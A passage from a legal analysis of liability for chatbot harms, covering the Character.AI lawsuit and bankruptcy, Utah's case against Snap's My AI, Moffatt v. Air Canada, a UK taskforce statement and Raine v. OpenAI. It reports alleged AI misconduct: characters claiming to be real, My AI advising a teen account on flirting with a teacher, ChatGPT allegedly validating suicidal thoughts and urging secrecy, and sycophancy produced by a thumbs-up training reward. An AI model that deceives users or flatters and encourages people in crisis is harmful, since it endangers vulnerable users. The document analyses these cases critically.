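Several other claims did not depend on whether the app was a product. The court held that the defendants owed a duty of care under negligence law because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk they could control. This reasoning matches the control principle, although the order attributes the release to "Defendants" together when only Character Technologies had released anything. The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim on the grounds that Garcia had not shown a habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's technology. The court found it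 enough, for now, that she said she would have kept him off the app had she known the danger. A deceptive practices claim survived because the complaint alleged that characters insisted they were real and that Sewell believed it. The court dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct had been directed at Sewell and not at his mother.

### The free speech defence

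The defendants' main argument, which would have ended the case, was that Character.AI's output is speech and that its users' First Amendment right to receive it bars every claim.

The court accepted the first step, that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. It relied on older cases in which a beer seller challenged a sales restriction on behalf of young male customers and a lecturer asserted unmarried people's right to obtain contraceptives.

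The First Amendment defence failed, for the time being, because the defendants had not shown that the output was speech. They compared characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected in some form under the First Amendment. The court replied that a resemblance was not enough and that the defendants had to explain how the characters were similar to these. Games count as speech because they communicate ideas, and a platform's moderation of posts can count because it reflects the platform's own choices. The court then drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool that decides for itself what is "hateful". Barrett asked whether any human had made an expressive choice in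 the second case. The court thought Character.AI's output looked more like that case.

The court said it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, a narrower ruling than some headlines suggested. The defendants could have raised the free-speech defence again with evidence about how people at Character.AI shaped the characters.

They also had a better argument than the order gives them credit for. If the right belongs to the listener, it is not obvious why a human must have chosen the words, since readers can take ideas from a text that nobody intended. The trouble is how far this reaches. A right based only on what users get out of text would also cover a wrong dose from a medical app, and would leave very little of product liability for chatbots. Nor does calling something speech end every lawsuit over it, as defamation law shows. (The order does not discuss Section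 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.)

### Google as a component manufacturer

Google said publicly that it did not create, design or manage the app. In court it argued that it had neither manufactured nor distributed Character.AI, that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in the app, and that Google was only an investor and service provider.

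Florida follows the usual American rule for component manufacturers, so Garcia had to allege either that Google's component was itself defective or that Google substantially participated in integrating it into a defective product.

The Florida district court let Garcia proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app, because she alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. It would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, and this limit protects anyone who publishes research. The court cited a case in which generic drug makers copied a brand-name company's label, and the copying did not make that company a supplier.

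The court pointed to Google's cloud services as support for the claim of participation. According to the complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's specialised chips. The court pointed to the model's human-like nature as support for the claim of a defect, because it allegedly led Sewell to read too much meaning into the text.

The cloud argument is the weak part. The order cites a case in which a company that designed car seats with Saturn had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car. It's hard to see why renting out chips should count for more. The app could not have existed without the chips, but the same is true of electricity, so supplying something the app needed should not be enough to count as substantial participation.

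A second difficulty is locating the defect. The court listed human mannerisms among the app's design choices when it discussed whether the app was a product, but it found the same human-likeness in the model when it discussed Google. These findings could both be right, but if the trait came mostly from character descriptions and instructions that Character Technologies wrote, a claim that Google's component was itself defective would fail, and Garcia would need the more demanding theory of participation. Only evidence about how the companies built the model and the app could have settled this.

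A supplier that licenses a model on standard terms and never sees the customer's interface is in a safer position than Google was. Under Florida's rule, Company A in the symptom app example would have a good defence on both grounds. Awkwardly, the rule treats a supplier that reviews its customers' designs for safety as participating more than one that doesn't, so lawyers may well advise suppliers against such reviews.

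### Google as an aider and abettor

Garcia's other theory, aiding and abetting, did not depend on Google having supplied a component. A company aids and abets a wrong if someone else commits it and the company actually knows of the wrong and substantially assists it. Carelessness about the facts is not enough, nor is providing a routine business service.

Garcia relied on Google's own research to argue that Google knew of the defect. Google employees had studied the dangers of its language models and worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to the text. The court held that this went beyond ignoring red flags and could support an inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

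On whether Google assisted Character.AI, the court distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for helping the terrorist group ISIS because ISIS had used the same services as everyone else. Garcia alleged that Google's cloud services were open only to sophisticated customers and were adapted to Character.AI's needs. This evidence is more relevant here than under the component theory, because the question is how much Google helped, not what it built into the app. Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a strict liability wrong, because strict liability does not require knowledge. The court disagreed. A plaintiff can still prove that the helper knew, even where the law does not require the main wrongdoer to have known.

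Even if Google knew that LaMDA could mislead people, it did not necessarily know that a later app, with its own age policy and characters, was defective. The allegation also gives companies another reason not to look for dangers, since Google's studies of a model it declined to release became the evidence against it. Garcia would answer that Google then helped someone else release much the same thing. She alleged that the founders set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, and that the 2024 deal left "a shell of a company".

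### Settlement before trial

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, without disclosing the terms. The lawsuits accused Character.AI of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

Because the case settled, no jury decided whether any feature of Character.AI was defective or whether one of them caused Sewell's death. No witness explained in open court whether the model came from Google, and nobody divided responsibility between the two companies. There was no appeal, so the ruling that the app was a product remains one trial judge's opinion, which other courts may follow or ignore. Later victims do not learn the settlement amount. A model supplier drafting a contract today knows that claims like Garcia's can survive a motion to dismiss,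 but not whether they can win.

The families had good reasons to settle anyway. A trial would have made a child's private messages public, and an appeal on free speech could have taken years. Character Technologies was also in bankruptcy nine months later. Bankruptcy law can let an estate recover some payments made to creditors in the 90 days before filing, in this case from mid-July onwards. Any family paid by the spring was well outside that period, but a family still owed an instalment in October would have become a creditor.

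### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits were only one of the reported causes. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports more than $50 million in debt and lists high development costs first among the causes. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that cites high costs "coupled with" potential litigation liabilities and dealings with regulators.

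Disney opened the auction with a $20 million bid for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims that the company holds against others. People often misdescribe this bid as an offer for the company. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published by the company, names a different bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the winner of the platform, the brand and the AI models, for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Dupré identifies the investment firm Octave Advisors as the bidder's backer. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Neither sale is final. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects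 to close both deals around the end of the month.

The two sales would bring in at most about $45 million in cash, against debts of more than $50 million. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, puts the company's losses at $8 million to $9 million a month. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. People with injury claims normally rank among the unsecured creditors, who share whatever is left.

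People with claims against Character Technologies usually can't pursue the buyers of its assets. The company is seeking to sell them "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so old claims would attach to the money from the sale rather than follow the app to its new owner. Buyers can lose this protection if people with claims were not properly notified. In 2016 a federal appeals court let some people with claims over faulty General Motors ignition switches pursue the company that had bought GM's business in bankruptcy, because the old company knew or should have known of the defect and had not notified them directly. Character Technologies says its 163 million users are not creditors and planned to notify them through blog posts and links in the app, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its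 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*. A teenager who was harmed and stopped using the app would probably not see either.

State authorities have the clearest claims still open. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Kentucky's January 2026 lawsuit against the company and its founders, and a case that Pennsylvania's medical board brought in May over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed doctor. A government can generally still enforce safety law against a bankrupt company, but its ability to collect money is limited. Private claims are harder to count after the settlements, but The News International listed private lawsuits among the company's problems in December.

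Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C. have also opposed the sale of user data, according to Giella. The company replies that the buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. Keeping that promise requires knowing which users are under 18. Bot Mutiny reports that the states told the court in October that the app lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and had probably classed many children as adults. That design choice, which Garcia complained about, now undermines the privacy protection in the sale. The states also noted that the ban on open-ended chat for minors is voluntary and that a purchaser could reverse it. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the company's safety standards. If it changes the design after the sale, it will be accountable for any harm those changes cause.

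### Who pays when the application builder cannot

Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million and finds the application builder 70 percent responsible and the model supplier 30 percent. Suppose also that the builder is bankrupt and its estate pays 20 cents on the dollar. Some states apply joint and several liability, under which the family can collect the full $10 million from either defendant, so the supplier pays whatever the builder cannot. Florida and many other states generally make each defendant pay only its own share. In those states, the family would get $3 million from the supplier and $1.4 million from the estate, and lose the remaining $5.6 million unless the builder had insurance.

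Under either rule, a builder's insolvency makes the claim against its supplier more valuable. Under joint and several liability, the supplier may also have to pay for decisions it never saw. A supplier's wealth is not evidence of fault, and if courts treated it as such, model developers would probably stop selling to small companies. But if suppliers were never liable, a large developer could leave its riskiest uses to a thinly funded partner, take its share of the income, and let the partner fail when the claims arrive. Garcia accused Google of something close to this.

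A supplier can deal with part of the problem in advance by contract. It can forbid certain uses or require the builder to cover any damages the supplier has to pay. It can also require the builder to carry liability insurance, which would do more for victims. If the builder goes bankrupt, its promise to the supplier becomes one more unsecured claim competing with theirs for the same assets.

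## Chatbots offered by Snapchat and Air Canada

Snapchat and Air Canada each offered a chatbot to people who had come to message friends or book flights. Few of these customers could have known who built the technology behind it. In both cases the legal claim was against the company that offered the chatbot, and nobody sued a model developer.

Snap, which runs Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI to all its users in the spring of 2023. My AI runs on OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI is the model developer. Snap designed the product around the model and offers it to the public, which makes Snap both the application builder and the deployer.

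Utah sued Snap in state court on 30 June 2025 under its consumer protection and privacy statutes. Much of the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* concerns older features such as disappearing messages, but almost 50 paragraphs deal with My AI. Redactions hide many details about what Snap's employees knew. Utah has not yet proved any of these allegations.

### How Snap presented My AI

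According to Utah, Snap automatically switched on My AI for all users, including children, placed it above their human friends at the top of the chat list, and gave them no way to remove it. Utah concedes that users can now unpin My AI and clear their conversations with it, but says it remains prominent.

New users see a pop-up warning when they first open My AI. State investigators found that restarting the app let users chat without clicking "okay" or seeing the warning again.

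Utah calls these choices "dark patterns", a common name for deceptive design. It defines the term as features that encourage people to use a feature, which is so broad that it would cover any well-placed button. The missing off switch is a stronger complaint than the pinning, because a user can scroll past a pinned chatbot, but a child or parent who doesn't want My AI has no way to turn it off.

The allegation about the warning is also stronger than it first looks, even though a one-time pop-up probably changes few people's behaviour when it works. Snap admits in its fine print that My AI's answers can be "biased", "misleading" and even "harmful", and it can hardly rely on having told users so if they can miss the pop-up by restarting the app.

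Another allegation concerns Ghost Mode, a setting that hides a user's location. The app tells people who turn it on that "your friends can't see your location". My AI can still access the location if the user shares it with Snapchat, and Snap discloses this only on a separate support page. The message is true of human friends, but Snap also markets My AI as a "friend", so a child could easily think the message covers the chatbot.

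The Utah Division of Consumer Protection also tested what My AI would say to children. The chatbot advised a 15-year-old test account on flirting with an adult teacher. When a user claimed to be eight, it kept chatting and asked what they liked to do for fun. It told a 15-year-old account "I'm safe to use", which Utah treats as an assurance from Snap.

### What would remain with a different model

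If Snap replaced OpenAI's model with a competitor's and changed nothing else, My AI would still be on by default and impossible to remove. The warning would still be easy to skip, and the Ghost Mode message would be just as incomplete. Utah also alleges that Snap tested My AI for an unusually short time before release, and replacing the model would not fix that either.

A more careful model might not have given the advice about the teacher, although Snap could also have blocked it with a filter. The conversation with the supposed eight-year-old is harder to attribute to either the model or the interface. A better model might have ended it, but Snap could also have programmed the app to end a chat when a user claims to be under 13, Snapchat's minimum age.

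Utah's claim that Snap lied about safety depends partly on the model too. Snap told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that it had programmed My AI to follow its Community Guidelines and to consider a user's age group. Utah says this was false because My AI often broke the guidelines. Snap could have avoided the alleged falsehood by using a model that followed the guidelines more reliably or by claiming less about the one it had.

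The layout matters more when the answers are bad, because the two multiply:

harmful exchanges = people who use the chatbot × messages per person × share of messages that get a harmful answer

As a hypothetical example, if 100,000 teenagers choose to switch on a chatbot, each sends 50 messages a year, and one message in 10,000 gets a harmful answer, there are 500 harmful exchanges a year. If the app instead pins the chatbot and switches it on for everyone, and 400,000 teenagers use it just as much, there are 2,000. Halving the rate of harmful answers would cut this to 1,000, still twice as many as with the original model and an opt-in button.

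In this example, the default accounts for 1,500 of the 2,000 harmful exchanges, or 75 percent, which is enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard. The shaded confidence display fell far short of that standard. Decisions about who encounters a chatbot can therefore be easier to link to an injury than decisions about how its answers look. Utah is suing over Snap's practices, so it does not need to prove that link for a particular child, but a family that sued might have to.

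### Why Utah did not sue OpenAI

Utah sued only Snap. It calls OpenAI the "behind-the-curtains operator" of My AI when it alleges that Snap did not properly tell users that OpenAI receives and stores what they type. "Operator" overstates OpenAI's alleged role, since nothing in the complaint suggests that OpenAI pinned the chatbot, decided to offer it to 13-year-olds or wrote the warning.

The choice of law also explains why Snap was the defendant. Utah's consumer statute targets deceptive and unconscionable practices, and Snap was the company that dealt with Snapchat's users and made them promises about safety.

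Utah also cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 against Snap, in which OpenAI warned that the model was not fully reliable and that its limitations created "significant and novel safety challenges". Utah argues that companies building on such a model must therefore test it thoroughly, monitor it and add safeguards. The warning helps to show what Snap, as OpenAI's customer, should have known, whereas in the Character.AI case Google's research on the dangers of its models supported the claim that Google itself knew of a defect.

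This gives developers a good reason to publish what they find, but a general warning shouldn't be enough to clear them of responsibility. Snapchat was known to have a young audience, and a developer can refuse a customer or set conditions in its contract.

### Snap's defence and the state of the case

The Washington Post tested My AI in March 2023, when only paying subscribers had it, and found that it gave accounts registered to teenagers advice on hiding alcohol and on sex with an adult. According to Utah, Snap played down the results as typical of experimental technology and released My AI to everyone soon afterwards. Calling a product experimental is a reasonable answer when adults have signed up to try it, but much less so when the company switches it on for every child with an account.

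Snap has stronger arguments. Many apps promote their own features at the top of the screen, and users can now unpin My AI. The state's investigators also asked leading questions. One, posing as a 15-year-old with a crush on a teacher, told the chatbot that she wanted to "push the boundaries". But teenagers ask leading questions too, and Snap had said that My AI would take their age into account.

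Snap sued in federal court to challenge Utah's use of consumer protection law to regulate how the platform deals with minors. Judge Jill Parrish dismissed the suit on 24 March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement*, 2026). She held that a federal court should stay out because it might unduly interfere with Utah's case in state court. Her ruling did not address whether My AI was unsafe or Snap had deceived anyone. It left those allegations to the state court, which has issued no reported decision on them.

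West Virginia brought a similar consumer protection case against Snap on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026) describes an allegation that Snap first released My AI to paying subscribers, including thousands of teenagers, to "test new features at scale". If West Virginia can prove this, Snap will find it hard to argue that it tested the product before children used it.

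### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Utah treats the chatbot's statement "I'm safe to use" as Snap's own assurance, which assumes that what a chatbot says counts as a statement by the company. A Canadian tribunal had already decided whether it does, in a dispute over plane tickets.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept such requests after the trip.

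Moffatt bought flights there and back for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused to grant it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are Rivers's paraphrase, though people often quote them as Air Canada's own.

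Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there. This seems clearly right. Even if the chatbot were an agent, Air Canada would normally still be responsible for it, as companies are for their sales staff. Treating it as an independent person would leave Moffatt with a claim against something that has no money and no legal existence.

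### Why the airline had to pay

Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which allows people to recover losses they suffer by relying on a careless false statement. In Canada a claimant must prove that:

- the defendant owed them a duty of care;
- the defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- the defendant was negligent in making it;
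- the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- the reliance caused a loss.

The duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer, and the statement was plainly wrong. Rivers also believed Moffatt's evidence that they would not have flown at the last minute if they had to pay full price.

The finding of negligence has the least support. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but had no evidence about how the mistake arose or how the airline had tested the chatbot. This comes close to treating a false statement on a company's website as proof of carelessness. That is sensible for a claim of a few hundred dollars, because the customer has no access to the company's records. A company facing a much larger claim would probably dispute this point more strongly.

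Air Canada's best argument was that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.

The chatbot gave the customer little reason to click the link in its message, which led to the correct page. Its answer was already complete, with a form and a deadline, and nothing about the link suggested that the page would contradict it. Links can even discourage checking, because they tend to raise people's trust in an answer, as Li and Aral found. Air Canada could have made more of the link in its defence, since the correct page was one click away and perhaps someone about to spend C$1,640 should check. But the airline could also have discovered the conflict between two parts of its own website far more easily than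 a grieving customer could.

Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The damages should have been C$670.88. Two slips of C$10 in the arithmetic both went against Moffatt.)

### How much weight the ruling carries

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is an online body that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Its rulings do not bind other courts. An employee represented Air Canada, which tried to rely on its contract terms without giving Rivers a copy. Another company might do better if it produced a clause about chatbot errors.

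Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the software may have been a script with no language model. The decision doesn't mention an outside supplier, so it offers no guidance on how to divide responsibility between a deployer and a model developer. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools, which is fairer than calling it a landmark on generative AI.

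A more senior court, the German appeals court Oberlandesgericht Hamm, has since reached a similar result. It held that a company could be responsible for inaccurate statements by the chatbot on its website, according to Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech*. The judges attributed the chatbot's answers to the company rather than to an independent third party.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

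*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing English law would deal with AI harms that nobody intended. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published the statement in July 2026. It is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

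The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain. Where no contract settles the dispute, a claimant will usually have to prove negligence. In England, strict product liability generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so an injured user of a chatbot like Character.AI could not easily bring a defective product claim like Garcia's.

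The statement favours developers of general-purpose models. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that such a developer is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model. The developer of a narrow application, however, may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful.

A lot depends on what counts as "unforeseeable". The taskforce thinks it may be difficult to show that a developer could foresee one particular use of a model that people can use for almost anything. But any developer of a general-purpose chatbot model can foresee that people, including children, will ask about their symptoms.

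The taskforce also suggests that an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has issued updates to address risks. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage safety updates, but adds that failing to issue them could itself be negligent.

The taskforce largely agrees with Rivers about who is responsible for a chatbot's false statements. A developer is unlikely to count as making a statement to the chatbot's users. A court is more likely to attribute the statement to a business that presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority, which a business may do just by putting the chatbot on its website. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that English courts have not yet decided the point.

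According to Slaughter and May, the taskforce would look for careless decisions in design, testing or deployment that allowed the false output, rather than rely on the output itself. In England, Moffatt would therefore have needed more evidence of carelessness. The taskforce eases this burden by suggesting that courts can draw inferences against a company that failed to keep relevant records. It also suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards to work out what caused a harm. Such a simulation could apply the fixed-weights test directly by running the same model with and without a warning or filter.

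Labels on the screen can change who is legally responsible. If a business clearly labels a chatbot's output as AI-generated and unreviewed, a court is less likely to treat the business as having made the statement. The business may still have implied something about how well it built or tested the chatbot.

This could allow a company to put its brand on a chatbot, benefit from customers' trust, and use a line of grey text to pass the risk back to them. Requiring the label to be clear gives customers some protection. An airline would also struggle to persuade a court that its chatbot's statements about its fares were not made on its behalf. Snap might have more success disclaiming answers about homework or history, but not "I'm safe to use", because that is a claim about Snap's product.

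Users can lose part of their compensation if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route avoids them. Moffatt had no such knowledge. Enyo Law says courts are less likely to blame ordinary consumers than commercial users.

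Some deployers can be liable even if they took every reasonable step to prevent harm, because English law gives hospitals and employers certain duties that they cannot delegate. If a National Health Service trust uses a company's diagnostic tool and a fault in it harms a patient, the trust could have to pay and then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. If Clinic C in the symptom app example owed its patients such a duty, the injured patient could claim against the clinic without working out which company removed the caveats. The clinic would have to recover the money from Company B, and would bear the loss itself if Company B had gone bankrupt.

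## ChatGPT, where one company controls model and interface

OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and designs the app, so people who sue over it don't have to work out which company made which choice. Megan Garcia had to do that when she sued Character.AI and Google. With ChatGPT, whether the weights or the interface caused the harm matters much less for deciding who pays, but it still affects what a claimant can prove and what a court can order.

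### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint*, whose allegations no jury has tested, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices.

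Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and gradually began to confide in it. According to the Raines, his use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

Their allegations cover every layer of the product.

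| Alleged defect | Where it sits |
|---|---|
| Flattery and validation, even in a crisis | Weights |
| Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | Weights, though the product layer could limit the length |
| Memory of personal details, on by default | Product layer, with an interface setting |
| No intervention when software flagged his messages | Product layer |
| Rules against ending conversations about suicide | Written policy, applied through training or the system prompt |
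| Offers to keep talking | Interface as the user meets it, but the model writes the words |
| Human-like presentation, with expressions of empathy | Interface as the user meets it, but the model writes the words |
| No age verification | Interface for the check, product layer for what follows from it |

The offers to keep talking show how blurred the line between interface and model can be. In some products, a follow-up prompt is a button that a designer has placed under the answer. The offers the Raines quote, such as "I'm here if you want to talk more", were sentences in the answers themselves. A company can delete a button quickly, but to stop a model from writing such sentences, it has to retrain the model or write a system prompt, which may not work every time.

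Whether a fault lies in the model or the interface could affect which claims survive. In Garcia's case, the Florida court allowed product claims over the app's design but not over the ideas it expressed. A California judge who drew the same line would probably accept a claim about age checks more readily than one about flattering words. The distinction also matters to other companies, because OpenAI licensed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to outside application builders. Their products would inherit a fault in the weights but not ChatGPT's memory feature.

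### The flagged messages

The strongest allegation about the product layer concerns OpenAI's moderation software, which scans messages for dangerous content. The Raines allege that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Nothing ended the conversations, alerted his parents or made sure he reached human help. OpenAI could have made the flags trigger a response without changing the model's weights.

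The Raines point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and lyrics, which they take as evidence that OpenAI knew how to stop it. But OpenAI explained in a copyright case, which the Raines also cite, that models learn such refusals partly through training, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI simply left a switch off.

It is also hard to say what the software should have done. Ending the conversation could leave a person in crisis alone. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and directing the user to someone they trust or to a crisis line. The Raines put the software's accuracy at up to 99.8 percent. If that meant two mistakes in every 1,000 messages, a service handling a billion messages a day would make two million mistakes daily. That would be tolerable if each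 mistake only showed someone a helpline number, but not if each one sent the police to their home.

### The written rules

The Raines rely heavily on changes to OpenAI's written rules. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, in conversations about mental health, ChatGPT should encourage people to seek support and offer them crisis resources, but should not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

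The Raines overstate the old rule when they describe this as the removal of a ban on discussing suicide, since someone who admits to feeling suicidal is not asking for content that promotes suicide. The February version still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. It is reasonable to think that "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to a person in distress, but a rule against ever quitting the conversation is hard to defend when the conversation itself is making things worse.

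The Model Spec is also a document that changes ChatGPT only when OpenAI trains a model to follow it or puts its contents into a system prompt, so a rule published on 12 February may not have affected Adam's conversations the next day. The Raines stress that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, but his use had been growing since the autumn. Only OpenAI's records can show when the new rules began to affect the model he was using.

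The evidence about long conversations is better. In OpenAI's tests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts but 73.5 percent on conversations with several turns, according to figures the Raines take from OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5. The conversations may also have used harder prompts. But on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange goes on. This is a weakness in the weights that OpenAI could have reduced in the product layer, for example by having a second model review any conversation that passed a certain length.

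### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Claims Journal (2025) reported that, in its November 2025 answer to the suit, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts dating back several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) accuses the family of quoting "selective portions" of his chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the Raines later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

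The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that it took some care. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. A message that appears 100 times probably becomes much less effective, just as Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. The Raines also say that ChatGPT often gave no warning.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are serious evidence of another cause, but they don't rule out liability, because in California a defect has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, not the only cause. The Raines also have to contend with American courts often treating suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though with exceptions. In a newer case, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several families, describes Mathias Habib as a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems who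 died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. If that is accurate, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that something else caused his death, because it could not point to an earlier illness.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI also attributes the harm to Adam's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, and argues that he broke terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm.

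"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in that list, because OpenAI had banned the use and had written instructions for conversations about suicide. Manufacturers generally have to design for misuse they can reasonably foresee. American law also lets minors cancel most contracts, so the terms may not have bound a 16-year-old.

OpenAI would have a better argument if a user had lied to get past a safeguard, for instance by claiming to be writing a story. But the design also affects how easily such a lie works. The Raines allege that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. If a model follows those rules, almost any false explanation will get a user past the safeguard.

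### The withdrawn update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained within days. OpenAI withdrew it and published an explanation on 2 May. Engineers had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

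OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and so had its A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. To repair the damage, the company first edited the system prompt, then rolled back to the previous version of the model.

The flattery came partly from the interface, though it was also a fault in the weights. Editing the system prompt reduced it, but OpenAI had to replace the weights to remove it. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time, and people tend to like agreement. If OpenAI had used buttons to ask users a week later whether an answer had turned out to be right, it would have collected different training data and perhaps produced a less flattering model.

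The fixed-weights test misses this because the interface had helped shape the weights. The test works for harm that the current interface causes directly, but if a model was trained on its users' reactions, assigning accountability also requires asking how the company collected and interpreted those reactions.

For OpenAI this makes little difference to accountability, because it designed the buttons, chose the reward and approved the release. Approving the release may be the easiest of these decisions to criticise, since testers had already raised doubts. In the symptom app example it would make a large difference. If Company B's app had sent its patients' ratings to Company A for training, Company B would have contributed to a fault in a model it did not build, and Company A would have chosen to trust ratings from patients who could not tell good advice from bad.

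The Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote that about the April update, which it released after Adam had died. The versions he used may well have flattered him too, but his parents will need other evidence of that.

### Evidence that could separate the layers

Experts would start with the release logs, which they can use to establish which model, system prompt and memory settings a user had on a given day, and whether a change came before or after a dangerous conversation. They could then rerun the conversation with one setting altered, much as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce suggested. They would have to do this many times because a model's answers vary, and they still could not know how the user would have replied to a different answer.

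A/B tests are stronger evidence about cause, because chance decides who gets which version. Suppose OpenAI had tested old and new weights with memory on and off, and had counted how many users in every 10,000 had a conversation flagged for self-harm. These numbers are invented:

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 2 | 3 |
| New weights | 4 | 9 |

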